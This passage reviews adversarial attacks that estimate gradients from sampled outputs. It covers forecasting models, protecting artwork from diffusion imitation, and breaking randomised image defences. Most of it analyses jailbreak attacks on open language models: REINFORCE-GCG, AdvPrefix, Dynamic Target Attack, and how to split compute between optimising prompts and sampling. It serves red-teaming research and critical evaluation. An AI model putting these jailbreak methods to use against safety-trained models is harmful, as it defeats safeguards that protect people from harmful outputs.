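Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, compared the two estimators on models that predict a series of numbers. Such a model reads past values, computes a Gaussian distribution for the next value, draws from it, and feeds the draw back in to predict the one after. The attacker looks for the change δ that solves

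min φ(E[χ(y)], t), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here y is a series sampled from the model when its input is x + δ, χ(y) is a statistic of that series, t is the value the attacker wants, φ is a distance, and ε is the largest change allowed. In practice, the attack minimised ‖δ‖ plus a multiple of φ and was run with several multiples.

The score-function estimator applies directly. For reparameterisation, each value is written as y_i = μ_i + σ_i · u_i, where μ_i and σ_i depend on the earlier values. The gradient therefore includes the effect of one day's price on the forecasts for later days.

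For the stock task, the model took 241 daily prices of an S&P 500 company as input and forecast the next ten. The decision was to buy if the 95% confidence interval for the expected return lay above a threshold, and to sell if it lay below. The attack was meant to reverse that decision, or to produce a buy or sell decision when the original result was uncertain. At perturbation size 0.1, attacks using reparameterisation succeeded in 16% more cases than those using the score-function estimator. A perturbation of this size could change one price by 10%, or a hundred prices by 1% each. In a separate test, reparameterised attacks of size 0.016 were enough to make a trading strategy lose money.

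The electricity model read a week of hourly consumption and forecast the next day. The attacker tried to push the forecast for the eighteenth hour up or down by half. With a perturbation of size 1, the reparameterised attack lowered that forecast by at least 20% for 70% of the test series. The score-function attack was weaker.

These tasks favour reparameterisation because the outputs are continuous and the attacked statistics are smooth. Dang-Nhu and colleagues also forecast whether a price would reach a given level. Plain reparameterisation would have given a gradient of zero on this yes-or-no statistic, but their main attacks don't target it. Their score-function estimator formula has no baseline either. This probably matters little for stock returns, which average close to zero, but a baseline might have narrowed the gap for electricity.

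### AdvDM: attacking the training loss

*AdvDM* is a method for protecting paintings from imitation. With a technique called textual inversion, an imitator can take a few pictures by an artist and find a new "word" that makes a diffusion model reproduce the style. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, add a faint pattern δ to each painting x before publication, to make the model learn the wrong thing. The pattern maximises the model's expected denoising loss:

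E[‖u − ε(x_k, k)‖²], where x_k = √α_k · (x + δ) + √(1 − α_k) · u

Here u is random noise, and ε is now the network's prediction of that noise. The timestep k determines the constant α_k, which sets how much noise to add. Training a diffusion model lowers this same loss.

Each of the 40 steps draws new noise u and a new timestep k, computes one gradient, and moves every pixel by one brightness level out of 255 in the direction that raises the loss. The total change to a pixel can't exceed 8 levels. Since u and k don't depend on the painting, this is a reparameterisation estimator with one sample per step. The random error in the gradient estimates partly averages out over successive steps.

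On photos of airplanes, the protection worked well against textual inversion. Precision, which measures how closely the generated images resemble the originals, fell from 0.66 to 0.04. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a distance between the features of the two sets of images, rose from 54 to 186. FID was 123 with 10 steps and 212 with 1,000, but 1,000 steps took 26 times as long as 40. More steps also make the search longer, so better averaging may explain only part of the increase in FID.

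Like the protections against AI editing that raise the same denoising error, AdvDM never evaluates a finished image, so a higher loss does not necessarily mean worse imitations. Liang and colleagues also want to make the painting improbable under the model by raising −log p(x + δ), but the denoising loss comes from an upper bound on this quantity. Training lowers the bound, which keeps the quantity beneath it low, but raising the bound does not guarantee that −log p(x + δ) rises.

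Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, an unfinished follow-up, tested the same loss on Van Gogh paintings against two kinds of imitation. They allowed a pixel change of up to 17 levels and generated 50 images for each setting. DreamBooth, unlike textual inversion, retrains the diffusion model itself. The table gives the precision of the imitations, so lower numbers mean better protection:

| Imitation method | Unprotected | Denoising loss | Unprotected, cropped and resized | Denoising loss, cropped and resized |
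|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | 0.90 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| DreamBooth | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

The denoising loss protected the paintings well from textual inversion but less well from DreamBooth, and it gave no protection from DreamBooth once the imitator had cropped and resized the paintings. A single-output loss, which pulls the painting's compressed representation towards that of a chosen target picture, did better against DreamBooth, with a precision of 0.26 before cropping and 0.58 after. Liang and Wu don't report how the loss relates to the damage from one painting to the next, so their evidence is indirect, but it does show that the benefit of raising the loss depends on what the imitator does afterwards. Someone testing this kind of protection should therefore generate images with each likely imitation method.

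### Randomised defences

Some defences for classifiers add randomness on purpose, so a gradient computed for one random draw may not help with the next. The usual answer, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradients from several draws at each step, in order to maximise the average loss over the random transformations t:

∇E[loss(f(t(x)))] = E[∇loss(f(t(x)))]

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used EOT to break two randomised defences. One of them, stochastic activation pruning, switches off random neurons. Its designers had tested it only with a single-step gradient attack. Averaging ten gradients per step reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, with pixel changes of about 8 levels.

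The other defence resizes and pads images at random. Its designers had attacked it with a small set of fixed resizing patterns, which reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues found that the original attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns. With EOT, accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten of ten random draws. An image that fools the classifier on 90% of draws would meet that standard only 35% of the time.

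More recent defences, such as DiffPure (2022), use diffusion models. DiffPure adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and classifies the result, in the hope that the attacker's changes disappear along with the noise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that estimates of DiffPure's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 fell from 70.64% in the original paper to 45.83% in a later evaluation. *ADBM* (2024) describes the stronger attack, which computes the gradient through the entire denoising process and averages it over many random draws. Adding more draws or steps did not make the attack more successful.

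In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of averaging alone by running a 20-step attack on DiffPure, first with one gradient per step and then with the average of ten. Averaging lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 69.04% to 55.96%. They also gave the attacker the exact random numbers the defence would use, and their two versions of DiffPure then lost most of their robustness. When the attacker knew only some of the numbers, the version that adds noise throughout kept much of its robustness. They conclude that these defences rely mainly on randomness and are often poor at removing the attacker's changes.

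However, an attacker who knows the random numbers has an easier task because the altered image has to work for only one draw, much as when attacking an image generator with a fixed seed. This result therefore doesn't show how well the defence would do against the best possible attack by someone who doesn't know the draw.

Thorough evaluations take a lot of computation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps with 20 draws each, or 4,000 gradients through the purifier for one run on one image. *TARO* (2026) reports that a variant of DiffPure fell to 0.0% accuracy under a different attack, which also averaged 20 draws. That attack makes smooth, large-scale changes and limits how different the picture looks instead of using the usual cap on each pixel, so the 0.0% isn't comparable with 45.83%.

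An attack's measured success also depends on how errors are counted. In a small test, *Keep It Real* (2025) started with 64 correctly classified images and estimated a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% after 100 attack steps. It also notes that a purifier's outputs vary so much that the classifier sometimes mislabels images it otherwise gets right. If an unaltered image had a 2% chance of being mislabeled on each run, the chance of at least one error in 100 runs would be 87%. A tester who counts any error as a successful attack therefore needs to run the unaltered images just as many times for comparison.

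### A random defence and a random generator

EOT applies the reparameterisation estimator to a classifier's loss. It works because the distribution of the random transformations doesn't depend on the image. The starting noise of an image generator doesn't depend on the prompt either, so averaging gradients over samples also works there if the judge is differentiable. A language model's token probabilities do depend on the prompt, and averaging the gradients of sampled responses' scores would give zero, so the attack needs the score-function estimator or a relaxation.

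Rare success is also less of a problem when attacking a classifier. The classifier gives the correct label some probability on every draw, and the attacker can usually lower that probability long before the label changes. When a yes-or-no judge scores a generator's outputs and every sample fails, the attacker can't tell from the scores how to change the input.

The attacker's goal may also differ between randomised classifiers and generators. The owner of a randomised classifier can run it many times and use the most common label. An attack that works on 30% of draws would then almost always fail, while one that works on 70% would almost always succeed if the wrong labels agree. But each user of a generator sees their own sample, so even a 1% success probability can matter.

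As with the attack on face paintings, a better average loss doesn't always mean more successes. Suppose a randomised classifier has two labels and the loss is −log of the probability of the correct one. On altered image A, the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 on every draw, so it is always wrong and the loss is 0.92. On altered image B, it gives the correct label 0.9 on 80% of draws and 0.001 on the rest, for an average loss of 1.47. EOT would select B for its higher average loss, although B fools the classifier on only a fifth of draws. Under the ten-out-of-ten rule, A would always count as a success and B would pass about once in ten million tests.

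## A full attack on a language model using sampled responses

Geisler and colleagues built the score-function estimator into two existing attacks on language models. They called their objective REINFORCE, which is another name for the estimator. The attack requires the model's parameters, so it suits developers testing their own models and anyone testing a model with public parameters. For each harmful request, it searches for extra tokens that raise the judge's expected score. The tester then generates an answer to the altered prompt and has a judge decide whether it is harmful.

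### One step of the attack

With greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the search that improves a suffix one token at a time, each step has four stages:

1. **Sample.** The attack collects up to four responses to the current prompt, each up to 128 tokens long.
2. **Score.** A judge scores the responses, and the attack turns the scores into weights.
3. **Propose.** The gradient of the weighted loss suggests replacement tokens. The attack uses them to build 512 candidate suffixes, each with one token changed.
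4. **Select.** The attack computes the loss for every candidate and keeps the best one.

Standard GCG has only the last two stages, because it always uses the same chosen opening.

Sampling new responses for all 512 candidates would be very slow, so in the last stage the attack keeps the responses and weights from the current prompt and computes how likely those same responses are under each candidate. If a candidate would lead the model to give a new kind of harmful answer, this doesn't count in the candidate's favor until the attack has adopted it and sampled again.

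The other search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). It lets each position in the added text hold a blend of tokens, moves all the blends a little along the gradient, and then projects them back to valid blends that are close to single tokens. Before generating responses, it replaces each blend with its largest component, so the model always answers a prompt made of real tokens. Unlike GCG, which changes one position at a time, PGD can change every position at once.

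### Leave-one-out weights for three responses

The weight of a response is its score minus the average score of the other responses:

w_i = s(y_i) − (average of s(y_j) over the other responses)

L(x) = −Σ w_i · log p(y_i|x)

Lowering this loss makes responses with positive weights more likely and responses with negative weights less likely. Suppose the model gives a detailed harmful answer, a vague answer and a refusal:

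| Response | Score | Average of the others | Weight | Weight with the added constant | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful answer | 0.9 | 0.15 | +0.75 | +0.77 | More likely |
| Vague answer | 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.17 | Less likely |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.55 | −0.45 | −0.30 | Less likely |

The vague answer loses probability only because a better one is in the batch. If the other two responses had both scored 0, its weight would have been +0.2.

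When all the scores are equal, the weights are zero and the attack has no direction to move in. Geisler and colleagues therefore add an imaginary extra response with a score of 0.1 to each baseline. With three refusals that all score 0, each weight becomes −0.03, so the attack moves away from all of them. With three answers that all score 1, each weight becomes +0.3.

As a response's probability approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so a negative weight lets the search keep lowering the loss by making one refusal ever less likely, even if nothing harmful takes its place. This might help explain why Beyer and colleagues found that the REINFORCE attack, like standard GCG, mainly made refusals rarer. They first suspected a mismatch between the judge inside the attack and their own, but the pattern remained when they used their own judge inside the attack too.

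### Only one of the four responses is random

The score-function estimator assumes that every response is a random sample from the model. The attack uses one random sample and up to three other responses:

- The seed is a ready-made response, usually the same affirmative opening that standard GCG uses. The model may extend it.
- The random response comes from the model at temperature 0.7.
- The greedy response shows what the model says when it always takes the most probable token.
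- The earlier success is a harmful response that the model gave at some previous step. It joins the batch once the attack has found one.

Geisler and colleagues use this mixture because a safety-trained model rarely gives a harmful answer at the start of an attack. As in the earlier example with a 1% success probability, a batch of four random samples would usually contain only failures. The seed gives the attack a direction from the first step, and its score counts as at least 0.5 whatever the judge's verdict.

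At the start of the attack, the random and greedy responses are typically refusals that score close to 0. If the seed scores 0.5, its weight is 0.47 and each refusal's weight is −0.2. With these weights, the attack minimises the affirmative-response loss while also lowering the probability of the two refusals.

Storing successes matters because they may be rare. If 0.1% of the model's random responses were harmful throughout the attack, an attack that drew one response at each of 500 steps would have a 39% chance of sampling at least one harmful answer. Storing that answer lets the attack keep making it more likely in later steps, rather than using it in only one.

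In one attack on Llama 3 8B that Geisler and colleagues plot, the random response was harmful at step 7 and the greedy response became harmful at step 17. Further random responses then grew more harmful. The seed's likelihood rose at first but fell once the greedy response was harmful, so the attack had found a different way to succeed.

This mixture introduces bias. A seed that the model would produce once in a billion responses appears in every batch, so the attack optimizes something other than the expected score. Importance sampling could correct much of this by reweighting each response according to how often the model produces it. Geisler and colleagues mention the option but kept the simpler version because it worked. A full correction would also have given such a seed almost no weight, so the attack would again have depended on sampling a useful response by luck.

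Two further adjustments favour the beginning of a response. The first token counts five times as much as the 128th. If two responses share their first 30 tokens and only one turns into a refusal, the shared tokens get the higher of the two scores, so the attack doesn't push the model away from a promising start.

### The main results

Geisler and colleagues tested the attack on 200 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests with its own judge. They ran each attack once per request, generated one greedy answer of up to 512 tokens, and counted a success if the judge classified the answer as harmful. GCG ran for 500 steps with a 20-token suffix. PGD ran for 5,000 steps and could add 25 tokens on each side of the request.

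| Model | GCG, affirmative | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, affirmative | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

REINFORCE did better in all ten comparisons. The smallest gain, for PGD on Llama 2, was ten requests out of 200, which could be chance in a single run. The most quoted gain, from 35% to 73% on Llama 3, depends partly on the search method. With PGD, the old loss already reached 57% on the same model, and REINFORCE added only 12 points.

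A REINFORCE step takes longer than a standard one, but extra computation doesn't seem to explain the Llama 3 result. The team ran standard GCG for 5,000 steps on 50 of the requests, and the REINFORCE attacks still did better for most running times.

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B protected by circuit breakers, which turn unsafe answers into meaningless text. Standard GCG succeeded on 2% of requests and REINFORCE on 23%. The 50% reported in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, which used harmful answers from successful attacks on the undefended model as seeds and included only requests that had such an answer. If those were the 73% of requests on which REINFORCE had succeeded against the undefended model, and the attack would have failed on all the others, the rate for the full set would be about 37%.

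### Does the gain come from the output distribution?

Geisler and colleagues attribute the improvement to an objective that covers the whole output distribution. They tested this by adding the responses one at a time, using GCG on Llama 3 8B:

| Responses in the loss | Success, 128 tokens | Success, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Seed only (standard GCG) | 29% | 35% |
| Seed and random | 22% | 36% |
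| Extended seed and random | 24% | 34% |
| Extended seed, random and earlier success | 42% | 56% |
| All four, including greedy | 66% | 73% |

The random response is the only true sample from the current distribution, and adding it to the seed made almost no difference to the 512-token result. The large gains came from adding the earlier success and the greedy response. Geisler and colleagues say they ran their ablations on 50 requests, although the first and last rows match the results for all 200. With 50 requests, each success changes the success rate by two percentage points, so the differences among the first three rows mean little, but the later gains are probably real.

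The random response may still be useful for finding successes to store. In the plotted attack, the first stored success was a random response. This differs from its role in the theory, where random samples are used to estimate the expected score and so must show how common each kind of answer is. A search only needs to find a good target once. The team also tried more random samples per step, but this made little difference after accounting for the extra computation.

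A second experiment tested how the attack proposes candidates separately from how it selects among them. When the attack proposed tokens with the ordinary affirmative gradient but selected candidates with the REINFORCE loss, it still did well. Even random proposals with REINFORCE selection beat standard GCG by a large margin. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on the score-function gradient. With 512 candidates at each step, even roughly chosen proposals apparently include enough good ones.

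The selection stage, which seems to matter most, leaves out the fresh random response, partly because a single draw is so noisy. It ranks candidates by the seed, the greedy response and, once there is one, the earlier success.

REINFORCE has another advantage that has little to do with distributions. Once the greedy response is harmful, the attack rejects any candidate that would make it harmless again. At the end, it returns the best prompt from the whole run, with a large penalty for prompts whose greedy response wasn't harmful. The final test also judges the greedy response. Standard GCG never checks a response during the search, so it can move past a successful prompt without detecting it.

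A fairer baseline would have standard GCG generate a greedy response at every step, score it with the same judge, and return the best prompt. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the rise from 35% to 73% comes from a better loss and how much from keeping successes that the old attack would have discarded. The experiment with random proposals doesn't separate the two effects, because every variant that used REINFORCE also used it to choose the final prompt.

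### Better fixed targets

If much of the gain comes from finding a suitable harmful answer to target, a better fixed target should give a similar gain. The AdvPrefix method of Zhu and colleagues chooses such targets before the attack starts. Models without safety training write candidate openings in a style that suits the attacked model. The method then favours openings that usually lead to complete harmful answers and that the attacked model is already fairly likely to produce.

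The second criterion matters because a standard opening can be unnatural for a particular model. Llama 3 rarely begins an answer with "Sure" but often begins with "Here". Dropping the first word from the usual target let GCG reach a lower loss and raised its success rate.

With a 40-token suffix, AdvPrefix raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 16% to 70%. When the attack could rewrite the whole prompt, the rate rose from 14% to 80%. The method can also target any of four openings by minimising the negative log of their total probability. This raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 from 45% to 60% with a 20-token suffix, but made little difference on Llama 3.

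Zhu and colleagues decided against sampling responses during the attack. Harmful answers can take many forms, so an accurate estimate would need many long samples at every step. AdvPrefix samples only before the search, to test the candidate openings.

Geisler and colleagues compared the two approaches using GCG on all 200 requests:

| Loss | Target or seed | Llama 3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|
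| Fixed target | Affirmative opening | 35% | 2% |
| Fixed target | AdvPrefix opening | 70% | 14% |
| REINFORCE | Affirmative opening | 73% | 23% |
| REINFORCE | AdvPrefix opening | 81% | 48% |

On the undefended model, changing the fixed target achieved nearly as much as switching to REINFORCE. Comparing REINFORCE only with the stock target opening would therefore greatly overstate how much the new objective helps.

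The defended model provides the best evidence for REINFORCE. Both attacks could use the same AdvPrefix openings, but REINFORCE succeeded on 48% of requests and the fixed-target loss on 14%. The paper's main text compares the 14% with the 50% from the selected subset, but the 48% is the better figure because it covers the same requests as the 14%. The result shows that an attack can do much better by adapting to the model's responses than by using a good fixed target. It doesn't show which part of the adaptation is responsible, and it relies on a judge that may be too generous to this defence.

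### The judge as reward and referee

The HarmBench judge is a language model that answers yes or no. The attack's score is the probability of "yes" divided by the sum of that probability and the probability of the most likely other answer. Most scores are close to 0 or 1, so they seldom distinguish a near miss from a plain refusal. To get more guidance, the GCG version of the attack also scores the first 20, 40 and 80 tokens of a response.

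For GCG, the same judge guided the attack and scored the results, so the attack would get credit for any answers the judge misclassified as harmful. The PGD experiments allow a check on this because a smaller judge, based on Mistral 7B, guided the attack, while the usual judge, based on Llama 2 13B, did the final scoring.

On Gemma 1.1 2B, REINFORCE's success rate was 96% according to the judge used inside the attack, but 70% according to the other judge for answers of the same length. Across the five models, the first judge's figure was 13 points higher on average. The average gap was only 3 points with the affirmative-response loss, which doesn't use a judge. REINFORCE therefore seems to exploit its judge to some extent. But it still beat the affirmative-response loss in the second judge's final results, so this can't fully explain the gains with PGD.

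The two judges were also built for the same benchmark and may share mistakes. Zhu and colleagues checked three judges against human labels and found the HarmBench judge less accurate than StrongREJECT. The HarmBench judge's errors could matter especially for circuit breakers. Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often starts to stutter late in its answers, and a judge may label such an answer harmful even though it would be of little use.

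### A rerun with sampled answers and another judge

Beyer and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that of Geisler and colleagues, reran the attack on 100 HarmBench requests. They used 250 steps instead of 500, kept the HarmBench judge inside the attack, and scored the final answers with StrongREJECT. They also sampled those answers at temperature 0.7. In each cell, the first number is the success rate of standard GCG and the second is that of REINFORCE:

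| Model | 1 sample | 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% / 37% | 65% / 68% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% / 37% | 73% / 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% / 4% | 12% / 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 6% / 12% | 37% / 54% |

REINFORCE scored higher in every comparison, but its lead on Llama 3.1 with one sample was five points, compared with 38 points on Llama 3 in the original work. On the model with circuit breakers, its lead was one point, compared with 21 in the original work.

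Several differences could be responsible. The attack had half as many steps, and StrongREJECT may be stricter about poor answers. Beyer and colleagues also normally sampled from the last prompt of the attack, so REINFORCE could no longer benefit from returning the best prompt it had seen.

The switch from greedy to sampled answers probably matters less. Across all of Beyer and colleagues' experiments, attacks succeeded 16.4% of the time with greedy answers and 14.1% with single random samples, a difference that was not statistically significant. But these averages cover several attacks, and the gap could be larger for an attack that checks the greedy answer as it runs.

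The gain with 50 samples was largest on the "deeply aligned" Llama 2, at 17 points. This model has learned to recover from harmful openings, so an attack that accounts for the rest of the response should have an advantage. The rerun is better evidence for the idea behind REINFORCE than for the size of the original gains.

### One target that keeps changing

*Dynamic Target Attack* (Xiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of aiming for the model's own harmful answers. The attack samples a batch of responses, picks the best one as a temporary target, takes a few steps towards it, and samples again. Within each round, it minimises a single-output loss. Sampling only supplies the next target, much as the random response in REINFORCE can supply a success to store.

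An August 2026 revision calls the method the Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack. The attack starts each round by sampling 30 responses at temperature 2, and samples more if none is harmful enough. GPT-4o rates the responses for harmfulness, relevance, usefulness, coherence and absence of refusal. The first 20 tokens of the best response become the target for up to ten steps. If the attack stops making progress, it lengthens the suffix.

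The revision compares attacks on Llama 3, Vicuna, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, with up to 300 optimisation steps each. On AdvBench, the set of requests from Zou and colleagues, the new attack had an average success rate of 98.8%, which the text rounds up to 100%, compared with 52.5% for REINFORCE. On HarmBench, the reported rates were 100% for the new attack and 48.3% for REINFORCE.

However, the REINFORCE in this comparison appears to be a new variant. It takes the four highest-scoring responses that have passed a harmfulness threshold, keeps the first 20 tokens of each, and computes leave-one-out weights for them. The original attack also includes the model's current greedy response, which is usually a refusal at first, and pushes the model away from it. The variant omits this response. Some of its early targets in the revision's examples are refusals, but nothing ensures that it pushes the model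 away from the greedy refusal. The variant succeeded on only 27% of AdvBench requests with Llama 3, compared with 73% for the original attack in its own test. The requests, judges and numbers of steps differ, but a gap this large is a reason not to treat the variant as equivalent to the original.

The rule for success also differs. Xiu and colleagues count an attack as successful if any response tested during it scores at least 0.6 on a combination of the five ratings. The main version of their attack tests one sampled response after each round, so it gets up to 30 tries. If each prompt had a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 30 tries would be 96%. Geisler and colleagues tested only a single greedy answer from the final prompt, so the 98.8% and the 73% measure different things.

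Using the same number of steps doesn't equalize the total computation either. Thirty rounds with 30 responses each would add 900 sampled responses, which don't count toward the 300-step limit, while standard GCG samples no responses during its search.

The limit can reverse the order of the older attacks. In the 2025 version, which used the recommended settings and GPT-4 as one of its judges, AdvPrefix succeeded on 93% of AdvBench requests with Llama 3 and GCG on 47%. In the revision, which used fewer steps for AdvPrefix and a different judge, AdvPrefix fell to 25% and GCG only to 42%, so the ranking depends as much on the test as on the attacks.

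These problems don't undermine the basic idea. In the ablation by Geisler and colleagues, success rates also rose sharply once the attack could aim for a harmful answer that the model had already given. Such a target is easier to reach than a stock phrase, and sampling again lets the attack replace it as the model's answers change. Testing whether one such target is better than several weighted ones would require running the original REINFORCE attack with the same number of sampled responses, judge and rule for success.

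Xiu and colleagues also report 100% success on each of 40 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They set no limit on the number of rounds, so the attack could continue until the judge accepted an answer, which makes the number of rounds more informative than the success rate. Llama 3.1 8B took 1.6 rounds on average, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, took 65. One request to another model took 926. Long runs also give the judge more chances to accept a harmless answer by mistake.

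## Dividing compute between improving the input and drawing samples

An attack on a language model uses compute to improve the prompt and to generate responses to it. Standard GCG usually runs 500 steps of prompt optimization and then generates a single response, which takes less than 0.01% of the compute. Beyer and colleagues investigated whether an attacker with limited compute would do better to stop improving the prompt earlier and draw more samples.

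### The budget problem

Let T be the number of optimisation steps and n_t the number of responses that the attacker samples from the prompt at step t. With a compute budget B, the attacker chooses T and n_1, …, n_T to

maximise the highest judge score among all the samples,

subject to Σ (cost of step t + cost of its n_t samples) ≤ B, summed over all T steps.

The attack succeeds if any sample passes the judge's threshold, so the attacker needs one harmful answer, not a prompt that works reliably.

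There are far too many ways to spread samples over hundreds of steps to test them all, so Beyer and colleagues compare three fixed schedules. With 250 steps and 50 samples, they work as follows:

- **Optimise, then sample:** all 50 samples come from the final prompt.
- **Uniform:** one sample comes from every fifth prompt.
- **Block:** ten samples come from each of the last five prompts.

Standard GCG follows the first schedule with one greedy response.

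Sampling only at the end takes full advantage of the optimisation, but success then depends on a single prompt. Suppose half the prompts from a run succeed on 4% of samples and the other half never succeed. Fifty samples from one randomly chosen prompt succeed at least once with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.96^50), or 44%. One sample from each of 50 prompts, 25 of which can succeed, gives a probability of 1 − 0.96^25, or 64%. But if the last prompts are much better than the early ones, the uniform schedule wastes most of its samples. The block schedule is a compromise between these two approaches.

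### What a step costs

Beyer and colleagues measure compute in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The table shows how many 256-token samples could be drawn with the compute used for one optimisation step. The last column multiplies this by the number of steps in their runs.

| Attack | How it improves the prompt | Cost of one step | Steps | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
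| PAIR | A second language model rewrites it | 35 | 20 | 700 |
| BEAST | Adds likely tokens one at a time | 45 | 40 | 1,800 |
| GCG | Swaps one token of a suffix | 92 | 250 | 23,000 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves handwritten templates | 322 | 100 | 32,200 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | Runs GCG with sampled responses | 392 | 250 | 98,000 |

Running a model on one token takes about two operations per parameter. A GCG step runs the model on 512 candidate suffixes, which on Llama 3.1 8B takes as much computation as generating about 22,000 tokens.

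The ratios are approximate. The operation counts that Beyer and colleagues list separately for Llama 3.1 8B give about 26 samples per step for PAIR and about 421 for AutoDAN. Operations don't translate directly into time, because a model generates a response one token at a time but can check many candidate suffixes at once. An attacker saves a similar amount of time only by generating many responses in parallel.

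The compute estimates for sampling also leave out the judge, which checks every sample. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) include it in *Risk Under Pressure*. Their judge has 8 billion parameters and processes about 2,000 tokens per verdict, while the attacked models generate about 250. If the attacked model is the same size as the judge, each verdict takes about eight times as much compute as the response. One GCG step would then use as much compute as about ten judged samples, compared with 92 samples without the judge. A smaller judge would allow more samples for the same compute.

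### Another step or more samples?

Stopping GCG 50 steps early frees enough compute to draw 50 × 92 = 4,600 samples, not counting the compute used to judge them. If the prompt at that point succeeds only 0.1% of the time, there is a 99% chance that at least one of these samples succeeds. An attacker who ran the last 50 steps and then drew one sample would need a prompt that succeeds 99% of the time to match this.

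The steps are the better choice if samples almost never succeed without them. If each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 4,600 samples have only a 0.5% chance of producing at least one success. If the 50 steps raised the chance per sample to 1%, even a single sample would do better.

For a small success probability p, the chance of success within n samples is about 1 − e^(−np), so it depends only on the product np. If another step costs c samples and raises the success probability to p′, it is worth taking when

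(n − c) · p′ > n · p

Suppose a GCG step would raise p by a tenth:

| Budget left | Current p | Success without the step | Success with the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 samples | 1% | 87% | 70% |
| 10,000 samples | 0.01% | 63% | 66% |

If the attacker has enough compute left for 200 samples, the step uses almost half of it, and a tenth more success per sample doesn't make up for that loss. With enough for 10,000 samples, it uses less than 1%. The break-even point is about 1,000 samples. A small improvement to the prompt therefore helps an attacker most when they plan to draw many samples from it.

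### What the experiments found

Beyer and colleagues ran all five attacks on the 100 HarmBench requests and four open models from their REINFORCE rerun. They saved the prompt after every step and later sampled responses to the saved prompts at temperature 0.7. This let them work out the result of any schedule without rerunning the attack.

The baseline was the usual procedure of running all the optimisation steps and generating one greedy response. Drawing more samples raised the attack success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same compute, or matched the baseline's success rate with as little as a hundredth of the compute. The three schedules gave similar results with equal budgets, and all did much better than the baseline.

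Running fewer steps and drawing 100 to 200 samples matched the baseline with the least compute. For causing more harm than the baseline, the best number of samples was usually close to 500, the largest number tested, so the true optimum may be higher. The best combinations of steps and samples were chosen after seeing the results, so an attacker who has to choose in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

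They also sampled responses to the original requests, without any attack. Setting these results beside those of GCG shows where optimisation was worth its cost:

| Model | Original request, 1,000 samples | 250 GCG steps, 50 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 45% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 9% | 12% |
| Llama 2 7B, "deeply aligned" | 9% | 37% |

The GCG runs used about 23 times as much compute as drawing the 1,000 samples. The extra compute raised the success rate by four percentage points on Llama 3.1 and quadrupled it on the deeply aligned model. A comparison at equal compute would need about 23,000 samples per request, and nobody drew that many.

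Many optimisation steps achieved little. Beyer and colleagues compared later prompts with the first one of each run and found that only GCG and, to a lesser extent, PAIR consistently improved. AutoDAN had little room to improve against Gemma and Llama 3.1 because its handwritten templates already worked well on those models. Some prompts became worse with more optimisation.

A tester can save a lot of compute by sampling before optimising. On Llama 3.1, sampling ten responses to each original request produced at least one harmful answer for 31% of the requests. Drawing ten samples takes less than a two-thousandth of the compute of a GCG run, so a tester who only wants one harmful answer per request could skip the attack on those requests.

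### Which model is more robust?

Under GCG, Gemma 3 1B looked more robust than Llama 3.1 8B with one sample (attack success rates of 25% and 32%) but less robust with 50 (73% and 65%). This can happen when one model's failures are spread over more requests. The figures would fit if, out of 100 requests, each sample had a 34% chance of success on 73 requests for Gemma and a 49% chance on 65 for Llama, with no chance on the rest. One sample would then succeed more often against Llama, but repeated sampling would succeed on more requests against Gemma. Feng and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal between two attacks on one model.

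With 100 requests, gaps of 7 and 8 points could each be due to chance. But the separate GCG runs that Beyer and colleagues used to test the entropy loss show the same reversal, with a gap of 17 points at one sample and 8 points at 50.

The ranking also depends on the attack. Llama was less robust than Gemma at both sample sizes under BEAST, but Gemma was less robust under PAIR. A claim that one model is more robust should therefore specify the attack as well as the number of samples.

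### Fewer refusals, but not worse answers

Sampling works well partly because of what optimisation does to the output distribution. The success probability is the product of two shares:

success probability = (share of answers that aren't refusals) × (harmful share of those answers)

Beyer and colleagues tracked both during their attacks and found the pattern described for Llama 3.1 in nearly all the models. GCG made refusals rarer on every model, but the harmful share of the remaining answers changed noticeably only on the deeply aligned Llama 2. Some very harmful answers appeared early in the runs.

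If a fifth of the answers that aren't refusals are harmful, eliminating refusals would raise the success probability per sample to only 20%. But 20 samples would then have a 99% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

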